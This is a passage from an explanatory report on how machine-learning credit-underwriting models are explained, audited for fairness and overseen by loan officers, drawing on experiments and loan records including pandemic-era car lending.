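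A lender can avoid the problem by reporting such inputs together, for instance as "income and debts", instead of ranking every input separately. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that developers of traditional scorecards try to remove overlapping inputs at the start. Machine-learning models tend to include them because the extra detail can improve predictions.

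### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

Retraining a model can change its decisions as well as the reasons for them. Two models that are each right about 90 out of 100 applicants agree on everyone if they make the same ten errors, but disagree on 20 applicants if their errors don't overlap. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that such disagreement is possible whenever a model makes any errors, because another model could make the same number of errors about other people.

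*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) describes an experiment with German credit data in which 1,000 models differed only in their random seeds. A filter for similar performance left 121 of them. A stricter filter, which covered both accuracy and the treatment of different groups, left six. Many people's outcomes still depended on which of the six a lender picked, and inconsistent decisions affected more people among the six models than among the 121.

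But models can also agree closely. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. It found many models that had similar accuracy but different internal weights, and the models agreed about individuals far more often than in the theoretical worst case. A lender therefore can't tell how arbitrary its decisions are without measuring how often similarly accurate models disagree about its own applicants.

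Disagreement between models is fairly easy to measure. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose retraining the model several times and reporting how much the versions conflict about each person, so that people can review the cases with the most conflict. A bank could send those files to underwriters. But the models may disagree because a file contains little useful information, in which case underwriters might not decide it any better.

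Experienced modellers knew about this problem long before boosted trees became common. In 2006, Gayler wrote in *Comment* that building a credit model requires many decisions with no obviously correct answer. Credit scorers therefore stayed with methods that produced similar models when those decisions changed slightly, and were unlikely to favour a new technique whose results differed from those of other methods. A bank could lose this habit when the people who had it left, and its usual accuracy reports would look the same.

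Agreement between models isn't always reassuring either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Anders and colleagues of two credit models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. The explanation for one model pointed to gender, and the explanation for the other to income and tax history. Comparing predicted with actual defaults in that data could not distinguish the models, but they might treat new applicants differently.

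### What an interpretable model gives up

Some researchers conclude that lenders should stop trying to explain complex models and instead use ones that people can read. In 2018 FICO ran a public competition for explainable credit models, and a team that included the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin won a recognition award for an interpretable model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry. It begins with explanations that a consumer might receive from a credit agency. The consumer reads that their low use of credit is good, "the lower the better", but also that having fewer than five accounts can look risky, and can't tell whether to borrow more or less.

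Their own model resembles a scorecard. It sorts 23 inputs into groups, scores each group, and combines the scores into an overall risk. Within a group, an applicant collects points for falling below certain thresholds. For example, one input is an outside estimate of creditworthiness, where higher is better. Everyone with a recorded value starts at −1.094 points. The model adds 0.768 if the value is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, 0.748 more if it is below 71, and 0.782 more if it is below 64. An applicant with a value of 33 gets all four additions, for a total of 1.799, while one with a value of 73 gets only the first two, for a total of 0.269. Anyone can check these sums, and because each added amount is zero or more, a better value can never increase the risk.

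Chen and colleagues found that a carefully designed model of this kind can be as accurate as a black box. But their data favoured simple models, because it covered only about 10,000 applications and the 23 inputs were summaries that experts had prepared.

Comparisons on other data do show a gap, usually measured in AUC ("area under the curve"), which Kozodoi and colleagues also used for Monedo. AUC measures how well a model ranks borrowers. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who defaulted and one who repaid, the neural network would rank about 58 more pairs correctly than the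 logistic regression.

In the FinRegLab and Stanford test, the logistic regression scored 0.820 and the boosted trees 0.871. Supporters of complex models can attribute the gain to richer data, since the boosted trees used 652 inputs and the logistic regression only 44. The small neural network, a more flexible method than logistic regression, scored only 0.802 on the same 44 inputs. This result supports their explanation, though the researchers did little to tune the network.

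Companies in the study built six models of their own, including one that used just 20 inputs and a method meant to be easy to interpret. The worst of the six scored 0.844, so the 20-input model must have closed nearly half of the gap between the logistic regression and the boosted trees, and may have closed nearly all of it.

The scores that lenders already use may leave even more room for improvement. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a machine-learning model with a widely used conventional score and finds that the conventional one puts a substantial fraction of borrowers in the wrong risk category, especially near the bottom. This may be partly because score developers restrict their models to make them more acceptable to consumers. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters, because the formula is secret.

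A higher AUC doesn't always mean better lending. It counts every pair of applicants, including pairs that the lender would refuse either way, a weakness that *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) illustrates with ten applicants. Suppose that five would repay (R) and five would default (D), that the lender approves the top three, and that two models rank them as follows, with the safest first:

- Model 1: R R D R R R D D D D
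- Model 2: R R R D D R D R D D

Model 1 ranks 22 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.88, and Model 2 ranks 20 correctly, for an AUC of 0.80. But the lender would do better with Model 2, because Model 1 approves a defaulter and Model 2 doesn't.

A high AUC can also hide errors in the estimates for individual applicants. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports a test in which every applicant's true risk was known. The model's AUC was almost as high as the true risks would have achieved, but its estimates for declined applicants were typically off by 0.23 to 0.30 in log-odds. An error of 0.30 would turn a true risk of 10% into an estimate of 13% or just under 8%, which could change the decision if the lender's cut-off fell between the true risk and the estimate.

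### Lower scores for paying off debt

Tests can also reveal unintended outcomes before a lender uses a model to decide real applications. American Banker's *Machine learning's promises, pitfalls*, an industry opinion article, describes a test model that lowered the score on nearly 10% of consumer records after the debt was paid off. The article gives no details of the model or the data, so the example shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

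To check whether reducing a borrower's debt worsens their score, an analyst copies each record, lowers the debt in the copy, scores both versions and counts how many scores get worse. A model might learn this pattern if many people with no balance in the training data had stopped using credit after losing their jobs. The pattern could improve the model's predictions, but few lenders would want to give customers worse scores for repaying.

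Lenders use monotonicity constraints, such as the rule that higher income must never raise the estimated risk. With boosted trees, the software rejects any split that would break the rule. One of the company models in the FinRegLab and Stanford study was an XGBoost model with constraints on 187 of its 192 inputs. Like the other company models, it scored at least 0.844.

The constraint applies only when one input changes and all the others stay the same. Paying off a card may also reduce the number of active accounts or lead the customer to close one, so the score could still fall. An analyst has to change all the affected inputs together to find out. Somebody also has to decide which inputs should have constraints and in which direction. The data for the FICO competition came with a list of directions, but the list gave none for some inputs because their link to risk can go either way. Drawing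 up such a list takes credit expertise, and so does thinking to test what happens when a customer repays.

### Disparities between groups

Leaving race or sex out of a model doesn't stop it from treating groups differently, because other inputs can act as proxies. A postcode or a combination of harmless-looking facts may reveal a good deal about ethnicity. None of Alcarva's models used sensitive traits, but the logistic regression approved members of a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants, and the neural network at 0.58 times. If a lender approved 60% of the others, it would approve about 40% of the group with the first model and 35% with the second.

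Because a difference in approval rates can reflect a real difference in risk, Alcarva also compared approval rates among people who did repay, and found that the logistic regression approved those in the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often. The logistic regression was the interpretable model, so interpretability doesn't make a model fair. In the FinRegLab and Stanford study, complex models generally had smaller disparities than simple ones and predicted better.

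Correcting the problem reduced accuracy only slightly. Reweighing makes some past cases count for more in training, so that group membership and repayment are no longer linked in the data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced the AUC by 0.011. Another method trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and adjusts the first model until the second can no longer do so. This gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, still higher than the logistic regression's.

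Explanations were less useful for reducing disparities. When Blattner and colleagues dropped the few inputs that companies had named as the main causes of a disparity, the disparity hardly shrank and the predictions got noticeably worse. Automated searches through many alternative models found much better trade-offs between disparity and accuracy. FinRegLab concludes that the strongest methods didn't depend on first explaining how the model worked. These results support the view that a firm can control outcomes without understanding each decision, if it knows which outcomes to measure.

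Checking a credit model only for harm to minorities can miss other errors between groups. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform with fully automated approval and pricing. The lender earned 9.1% a year on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers, against 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups. The lender kept its risk score secret, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, which would explain the differences in profits. Adding race and gender to the model would fix these errors, but Coots and colleagues note that doing so would break US fair-lending law.

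Credit scores can also be less accurate for some groups without being too high or too low on average. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that the AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a common American credit score, was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Comparing average predicted and actual defaults in each group wouldn't reveal this, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

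### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model, the type of system behind chatbots, can read a whole application file, including letters and bank statements, and write a paragraph to justify its decision. It can therefore use written soft information, which a scorecard ignores. FinRegLab points out that conventional credit models learn from much smaller and more carefully chosen data than language models do, and that lenders limit how far the conventional models can update themselves.

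The language model generates this paragraph in the same way as any other text, so even if it reads like an underwriter's note, it is not guaranteed to describe what led to the decision. SHAP has faults, but it does measure how the model's output changes with different inputs. It is hard to use on a letter, because a letter has no fixed list of inputs and removing one sentence can change the meaning of the next.

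An underwriter can check whether the facts stated in the model's note are true. If the note mentions three missed rent payments, the bank statements will show whether they were missed. To find out whether those payments affected the decision, the lender has to remove them from a copy of the file and run the model again. The lender can also change something that should make no difference, such as the applicant's first name. If this reverses 12 decisions out of 500 and none of the notes mentions the name, the notes are leaving out something that affected the decisions, unless the reversals happened by chance. Some language models give different answers to the same file, so the lender should also run the unaltered files several times.

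### Whether staff would notice

None of these tests of credit models and explanation tools involves a loan officer, and finding out how people use explanations requires experiments with people. In the FinRegLab and Stanford study, the data provider required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies, so nobody at the companies could have noticed that a reason made no sense. An employee who sees one list of reasons for refusing Alice cannot tell that another run would have produced a different list.

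*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that earlier research on disagreement between models generally didn't test whether it affects the final decision when a person makes it. The study randomly assigned each college admissions reviewer to see scores from one of two equally accurate models. A bank could do the same with its loan officers. If their decisions simply followed whichever score they saw, their review would not be correcting for the arbitrary choice of model.

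## Experiments with loan officers, bankers and volunteers

Several lenders have run randomised experiments with their own staff, and researchers have run others with volunteers. Most of these experiments compare the quality of decisions made by people, models, or both together. They provide less direct evidence about whether experienced staff would notice a fault in a model, because someone who picks worse loans than the model on average might still see when it goes wrong.

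### Underwriters against an equation

The largest experiment took place at an American lender that buys car loans from dealers. The dealer sends a customer's loan application to several lenders, and those interested bid for the loan by offering terms. The borrowers in the experiment were risky. They paid about 19% interest on average, and more than a fifth defaulted.

From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application either to one of its underwriters or to an automated system that replaced them. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report in *Rise of the Machines* (2021) that the lender assigned about 2 million applications this way, and about 140,000 became loans. They measured profit as the present value of what the lender collected on a loan, minus what it had paid for the loan, divided by what it had paid. The underwriters' loans earned 26.4%, and the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points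 more, an improvement of 10.2%. The system charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, yet its borrowers defaulted 6.8% less often.

About 40% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to forecast part of the profit. The forecasts don't explain the result, because the gap was 2.5 points on the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their term.

In their online appendix, Jansen and colleagues describe the automated system as an equation with coefficients estimated by regression, similar to a scorecard. The lender's gain therefore came from a formula that a trained employee could read, not from an opaque model. The experiment is strong evidence that automated underwriting can beat people, but it can't show whether an opaque model would do better still.

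The lender's guidelines also had the underwriters sort borrowers into risk tiers and charge everyone in a tier the same interest rate, whereas the equation could charge slightly more for slightly more risk. Some of the 2.7 points may therefore come from this difference in pricing, which a lender could narrow without replacing its underwriters.

Pay is another possible explanation. Indarte (2021), an economist who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. They received the per-contract payment only if the dealer accepted the bid, and a lower interest rate made that more likely.

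Under one of the lender's rules, a high-risk borrower who wanted more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. The underwriters' loans bunched just below 125%, and there the system's lead in profit grew from 2.3 points to 7.5. For the first 18 months, the data showed no clear sign that these loans were doing unusually badly. After 36 months, the gap in default rates was 8 percentage points wider there than at nearby loan sizes. A manager who reviewed the loans after a year would have missed the problem, which in this case lay with the underwriters rather than the system.

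The system's lead was largest among the riskiest borrowers. The appendix divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income, and gives the system's lead in percentage points of profit:

| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

According to the published abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the system performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans. In this table, the system was still 2.6 points ahead with the safest group. Either way, the pattern counts against the common plan of giving the model the easy applications and experienced staff the hard ones.

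Jansen and colleagues, however, count a loan as complex only if predictions about similar past loans tended to be far off. This definition covers borrowers whose future is hard to predict, such as someone with a low score and an unsteady income, but not files in which the system has misread something, like that of the hairdresser with a recorded income of $300,000. People may be poor at judging such borrowers but still good at catching such mistakes. Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the pattern would again reflect the underwriters' pay more than their ability.

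The data leave out rejected applicants, so outsiders can't fully check that the underwriters and the system received similar applications. Indarte also asks whether an algorithm would do worse in fields such as small-business lending, which depend more on soft information. Underwriters at a car lender that never meets its customers have little chance to use such information.

### Letting people adjust the recommendation

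Most lenders can give a person a model's recommendation and decide how much freedom to allow that person to depart from it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this arrangement in *Machine + Man* with trade credit, which suppliers give when they let business customers pay later.

The 428 suppliers in the experiment subscribed to Credit2B, a service that uses a neural network to predict whether a business will pay on time. The service turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the limit. The instructions asked them to use it for "your expertise and private information". The other half saw the same recommendation without the slider.

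People made the decisions in both groups, and even those without the slider had some freedom to depart from the recommendation. Across the whole sample, the amount a supplier lent differed from the recommendation by an average of 62%. The slider made these differences about 18% larger than in the control group. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and Costello and colleagues stress that it does not compare the best machine with the best-informed lender.

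Customers of suppliers who had the slider, and so more discretion, went on to pay more promptly and have better credit scores. All of the improvement in credit risk came from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For firms with more public information, the model alone did just as well. The suppliers' notes suggest what information they had that the model lacked. For example, one customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

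When several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider ended up with worse credit risks but also won more orders. The model predicted only late payment, but suppliers also care about sales, so some of these overrides may have been good business. A bank that judges its staff's overrides only by defaults could likewise mistake a deliberate choice for an error.

The data ended in February 2019, only three months after the slider appeared. This matters less for trade credit than it would for car loans, because the debts are short-term and late payments show up quickly. Other limits matter more. The platform didn't record how anyone moved the slider, so the researchers had to infer its use from the amounts lent. One of their two measures of success, the customer's later credit score, is itself a model's output. Costello also sat on the company's advisory board.

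A German savings bank tried a similar arrangement with investment advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a neural network on more than a million past loans from a peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend to one another. The bank's customers would be able to invest in such loans. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each looked at ten loans and recommended whether to invest in each one. They then saw the AI's risk rating and gave a final recommendation. For two recommendations chosen at random, they earned €10 if the advice turned out to be right.

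The bankers took the AI's recommendations seriously but did not always follow them. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, and their risk ratings differed from the AI's by about one step on a seven-step scale. They were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI, but Yang and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

An experiment with 27 bankers is too small to show whether their involvement did harm, though that result is often read as showing that it didn't. A calculation from the p-value shows that the data are compatible with anything from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. A large benefit from the bankers' involvement is therefore unlikely, at least on these loans.

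The bankers had little chance to provide such a benefit. They saw the same seven facts about each loan that the neural network had used, including the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income and occupation. Costello's suppliers, by contrast, had dealt with their customers for years. This difference in information could explain much of the difference in results. Loan records from a small-business lender also fit this explanation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they collected and used more soft information. They added less when their interests diverged from the lender's.

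### Advice that sounds better with a banker attached

The savings bank then tested the advice on customers who came into its branches. Each customer received money to invest, made a first decision about ten loans, saw advice and decided again. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the banker-and-AI advice but was told that it came from a human adviser.

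Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially on risky loans. Yet the advice was no more accurate. The AI alone and the banker with the AI each gave the right recommendation on seven of the ten loans the customers saw. A further online experiment traced the effect to emotional trust in the adviser, and found no evidence that people expected better advice from a banker and AI together.

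In this setting the extra trust left customers better off because the advice was mostly right, but with a faulty model it could leave them worse off. Banks and regulators often present a human in the loop as a safeguard for the customer. Here the banker's presence made customers trust the advice more without making it more reliable. A customer who might have doubted a strange recommendation from a computer could accept it from a banker, which would remove the customer's doubt as a check on the model.

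### Knowing when to disagree

Adding a person reduces errors only if the person's overrides correct more errors than they add. In the earlier example, an officer who overrode the model at every disagreement corrected 20 errors but added 95, which raised the total from 50 to 125. If the officer could find a sign that helped show when the model was wrong, and overrode it in 12 of the 20 cases where it was wrong and only 6 of the 95 where it was right, the total would fall from 50 to 44.

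Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked for such a sign in a field experiment with people who evaluate loan applications. The evaluators worked with an algorithm under four conditions, with either limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Combining the evaluators with the algorithm produced better decisions than either alone, though the size of the benefit varied across the conditions.

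Evaluators who noticed a contradiction in the algorithm's output were more likely to disagree with it, and more likely to be right when they did. An invented example of such a contradiction is a recommendation to refuse an applicant when the main factors listed are a steady income and a clean repayment record. Evaluators whose way of deciding differed from the algorithm's also disagreed with it more, but this didn't improve the combined decisions.

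In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that showing the reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the AI but made their overrides more selective. The combination wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though too much disagreement made decisions worse. The article's introduction says the loan officers were encouraged to question the AI, but the experiment varied what they could see, and a general instruction to be sceptical might not have worked. Lu says the useful behaviour was sensitivity to inconsistency, not scepticism towards AI.

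This is some of the best evidence that people can check a model case by case. But a contradiction is useful only if the listed reasons reflect how the model made its decision. The tests of SHAP and LIME found that a poorly chosen tool can list reasons that have little to do with the decision. An evaluator who saw such a list would find contradictions in sound decisions, and would learn either to override good recommendations or to ignore contradictions.

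In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a related result from a large Asian microloan company. Its evaluators made better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The combination made them rethink their judgments, reduced gender bias and helped them notice links in the data that they had overlooked. The experiment resembles that of Wang and colleagues, and two researchers worked on both, so the results may not be independent.

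### What volunteers do with explanations

Earlier laboratory work was more discouraging. In a common design, a volunteer reads a loan application, decides alone, sees the AI's advice and decides again, so the researcher can count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used this design with eleven facts about each applicant. Other studies skip the first decision and count how often people follow advice that the researcher knows is wrong.

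*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) tested people who were not required to have lending experience. Without any explanation, they followed the AI's wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time. When they also saw which facts had influenced the AI, the figure was 62.5%, so this type of explanation, which lenders use most often, made no visible difference. When they saw the outcome that the AI predicted, the figure rose to 70.9%. Participants had some ability to spot errors, since they followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, with or without explanations.

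The field experiments of Lu and colleagues suggest that such findings don't apply directly to people who evaluate loans for a living. A volunteer who sees that "credit history" raised the estimated risk lacks the experience to judge whether it should have. The median participant in the 2022 study also finished in about ten minutes, which left little time to learn how the AI behaves.

Experience does not fully solve the problem, however. Outside lending, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals may have made worse decisions when recommendations came with explanations. A good explanation can make a bad recommendation persuasive. In the microloan experiment, professionals did better with explanations when they also had plenty of their own information to compare them with, and having that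 information may matter as much as experience.

The form of the explanation could also matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared four kinds: similar past applicants, the contribution of each fact, a simple rule, and changes that would have reversed the decision. Separate groups saw only the AI's advice or no AI at all. Each person practised on eight loan requests and then decided another eight. A study with so few cases can measure people's first reactions to an explanation, but it can hardly show how they would respond after a year of using it.

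### Choosing not to look

In all of these studies, participants saw the explanation automatically. At work, employees often have to click to see it, and may have reasons not to. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with online participants who acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. The lender would carry out a participant's decision if it was picked in a draw.

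Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants with the repayment bonus were more interested in the prediction and less interested in the explanation than those with the fixed bonus. When they knew that the explanation might involve race and gender, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it than the fixed-bonus group.

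Participants paid on repayment seem to have been avoiding the knowledge that the profitable choice might also be discriminatory, rather than just saving time. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even, the gap between participants on the two kinds of bonus almost vanished. Those who did see that race and gender had raised a borrower's estimated risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to depart from the AI's recommendation and treat the two borrowers equally.

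At a bank, an unintended outcome can last this way even though the model is explainable and the explanation is one click away. The employee can find the problem but has a small financial reason not to. An outsider examining the system would find a human in the loop and a working explanation tool.

The setting was artificial in some respects. Participants were recruited online, made a single decision, and had at most a dollar at stake. Real lenders can't use race and gender openly, so a loan officer would have to spot a proxy, which is harder to recognise and easier to excuse. But loan officers' bonuses are much larger than a dollar, and if a small incentive can make people look away, a large one might do so more often.

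Chan's second experiment removed the moral question and found that people undervalue explanations for a different reason. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid. Suppose the AI rates an applicant as high risk, and the application shows two years without a job. A participant learns that the applicant spent that time on a full-time professional course, which is no cause for concern. This knowledge is useful only if the AI based its rating on the employment gap. If the rating was based on something else, it may still be right. The explanation shows what the rating was based on, so it should be worth more to someone who knows about the course.

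Participants were willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation after receiving the private information. They seem to have mistakenly treated the two as substitutes. When Chan led them through the reasoning step by step, they were willing to pay 23.7% more for the explanation.

Costello's suppliers had private information and could act on it, and Lu and Zhang's evaluators did best when they had both information and explanations. A loan officer who knows the customer but not the model's reasons can't tell whether the model has already taken that knowledge into account, and may correct for it twice. If bank staff don't see this for themselves, as Chan's participants didn't, the bank may have to teach it. The lesson was short, which is encouraging, but online volunteers learned it for one task, which is very different from staff remembering it at work.

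### Pay, stakes and experience

Across the experiments, people did worst when they were paid for something other than a good decision. The car lender's underwriters underpriced risk when they were paid for winning contracts, while the savings bank's bankers, who were paid for accurate advice, did nearly as well as the AI.

But paying for results doesn't solve every problem. Chan's repayment bonus aligned the participants with the lender's profits and made them less likely to look for discrimination, which a lender should also want to know about. People attend to what a bonus rewards, and many of the unintended outcomes that worry regulators don't reduce repayment at all. For instance, a bank that refuses good applicants from one neighbourhood never sees the repayments it has missed. If the bank wants its reviewers to notice such patterns, it has to reward them for that separately or give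 the job to someone without a stake in the loans.

Higher stakes don't clearly make people better at checking, either. The car loans and trade credit both involved real money. An equation did better than people on the car loans, while more discretion helped with some trade credit customers. The stakes in the volunteer studies were small, but carelessness alone doesn't explain the volunteers' mistakes, since they could tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

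The effect of expertise matters most here and is the hardest to isolate. Professionals did worse than the equation at the car lender, roughly matched the AI at the savings bank and improved on the algorithm in Wang and colleagues' experiment. But these studies also differed in what the professionals knew, how they were paid and how good the model was. None compared experienced underwriters with newcomers on the same applications and with the same model, so the claim that experts catch errors that others miss has only indirect support.

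The experiments also tested people on ordinary errors more than on systematic faults. Every credit model makes some mistakes, and correcting a few of them is a different task from finding a systematic fault, which requires noticing that several odd cases have something in common. None of these lending experiments deliberately introduced a fault into a model to see who would notice it.

### Skills that fade over years

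None of the experiments could measure skill erosion. The bankers in Germany gave their advice within two weeks, the suppliers had their slider for three months, and Chan's participants made one lending decision each. The car-loan experiment ran for years, but by design the underwriters kept deciding roughly half of the applications, so it compared a machine with people in daily practice, not with people who had last underwritten a loan years earlier.

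If practised underwriters already do worse than an equation, a lender that replaces them loses little in everyday decisions when their skills fade. But the experiment doesn't measure how well the same people would perform as a fallback, and its results probably overstate the ability of anyone who has since stopped practising.

Loss of attention can appear much sooner than loss of skill. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with the help of AI, to test whether people make less effort when the AI is better. Yang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that recruiters screened less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much. Reviewing 44 résumés is too short a task for recruiters to lose their skill, so they still had it and weren't using it.

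A lender could directly measure whether relying on a model erodes its underwriters' skill. It would randomly assign them either to always see the model's score or to decide some applications each week without it. After two years, both groups would judge the same old files without the score, and the lender would compare their judgments with the borrowers' repayment records. Some files could contain a planted fault, to test whether practice without the score also helps underwriters notice faults.

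The experiment would need to be fairly large. If the underwriters who kept practising got 70% of the files right and the others 65%, each group would have to make about 1,400 judgments to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 50 files each for 28 underwriters, and more if individuals differ much in ability. A large lender could do this at modest cost while it still has that many underwriters.

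## Loan records: automated and human lending when conditions changed

The randomised car-loan experiment took place in a fairly stable economy. Distribution shift, when the economy no longer resembles the period a model's data came from, is a harder test. Researchers cannot create a recession for an experiment, so the evidence comes from records that lenders kept while conditions were changing.

### Car loans before and after COVID-19

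*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting of US car loans before and after the pandemic began. When lenders bundle car loans into public securities, US rules require them to publish details of every loan, including whether a system or a person underwrote it. The full sample has 4.45 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Ford Credit and Capital One relied almost entirely on automated systems, Nissan's finance company decided more than half of its loans by hand, and Fifth Third Bank used only human underwriters.

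The records don't show whether an automated decision came from a short list of rules, a scorecard or a machine-learning model such as boosted trees. The study therefore provides evidence about lending without human judgement, but little about opaque models. There was some opacity within these lenders, though, because when a system refers an application to a credit analyst, the analyst can't see all the factors the system used and judges the application independently.

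Systems approve the straightforward applications and pass the awkward ones to people, so directly comparing automated and human-decided loans would be misleading. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which the share of automated loans jumps, and found them at two lenders. Nissan's share rose by 16 percentage points at a score of 720, and Volkswagen's by 20 points at 660 and 24 points at 700. Borrowers with scores of 719 and 721 are much alike, but at Nissan a person is more likely to have decided the loan of the borrower with 719. Khoei compared about 180,000 loans on either side of these thresholds.

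The table shows how much more often automated loans defaulted than human-approved ones, in percentage points.

| Time since the loan was made | Gap for loans made before the pandemic | Change in the gap for loans made after it began |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | +3.6 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | +9.1 |
| 36 months | 1.6 | +14.3 |

None of the gaps before the pandemic was statistically significant. The later changes were, although the 12-month figure passes only the looser 10% test.

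After the pandemic began, automated loans also became larger compared with human-approved ones, both in dollars and relative to the value of the car. Khoei attributes this to underwriters becoming more cautious while the automated systems did not change. Government relief had temporarily raised many people's credit scores, and an underwriter could discount such a score or consider whether the applicant's industry was laying people off. The data contain no notes from underwriters, so Khoei infers their reasoning from the loan terms. Interest rates on automated loans also rose relative to those on human-approved loans, which may itself have caused some defaults.

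The gap narrowed later in the pandemic. Khoei suggests that by then lenders had updated their systems with new repayment data, which would make the damage temporary.

### What the 14-point figure means

Only 2.7% of the loans near the thresholds defaulted within three years, so an increase of 14.3 points needs some explanation. After the pandemic began, crossing a threshold raised the chance of automation by only about 5.6 points on average. Khoei's method attributes the whole change in defaults at the threshold to these few extra automated loans. Working backwards from the result gives roughly:

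0.8 points more defaults ÷ 0.056 more automation ≈ 14.3 points

The underlying difference in defaults was therefore about 0.8 points. Dividing this way is standard, but it also multiplies any other difference between the two sides of the thresholds by about 18. A 0.2-point increase in defaults above the thresholds, unrelated to automation, would have added about 3.6 points to the estimate.

The 14.3-percentage-point increase in default can't apply to every automated loan either. Khoei's averages imply that more than a third of the later loans near the thresholds were automated. If all of those had been 14.3 points more likely to default, at least 4.8% of the later loans would have defaulted, but the actual rate was below 2.7%. The estimate can describe only borrowers with scores between about 640 and 740 whose loans were automated or not depending on which side of a threshold they fell.

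The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% range of about 2.5 to 26 points. For loans made before the pandemic, the range for the 36-month gap runs from 11 points in favour of the systems to 15 points in favour of people. The lack of a significant difference in stable times therefore doesn't mean that the two performed equally well.

A second comparison, by Khoei, covers borrowers with all kinds of credit scores and compares fully automated lenders with those that used both automated systems and people. After the pandemic began, defaults at the fully automated lenders rose relative to the others by 1.2 points at 12 months, 1.9 at 24 months and 2.6 at 36 months. The increase was concentrated among riskier borrowers. At 12 months, it was 2.6 points larger for borrowers with below-median credit scores than for the rest.

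These sizes are more believable, but the two groups of lenders were already very different. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans from the fully automated lenders defaulted within three years, against 8.3% from the mixed lenders. If government payments then halved defaults everywhere, the rate would fall by 1.1 points at the automated lenders and by about 4.2 at the mixed ones. The automated lenders would seem to have done about 3 points worse, although nobody's judgement had changed. Khoei adjusts for credit scores and incomes, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

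The two comparisons agree, which is reasonable evidence that human underwriters coped better with this shock. But this was only one shock, and it was unusual because government support held up borrowers' finances and credit scores while many people were losing their jobs. In an ordinary recession, credit scores might fall as borrowers got into trouble, giving the automated systems better warning. The records also leave out refused applicants, so they can't show whether the cautious underwriters turned away people who would have repaid.

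### Too few underwriters to take over

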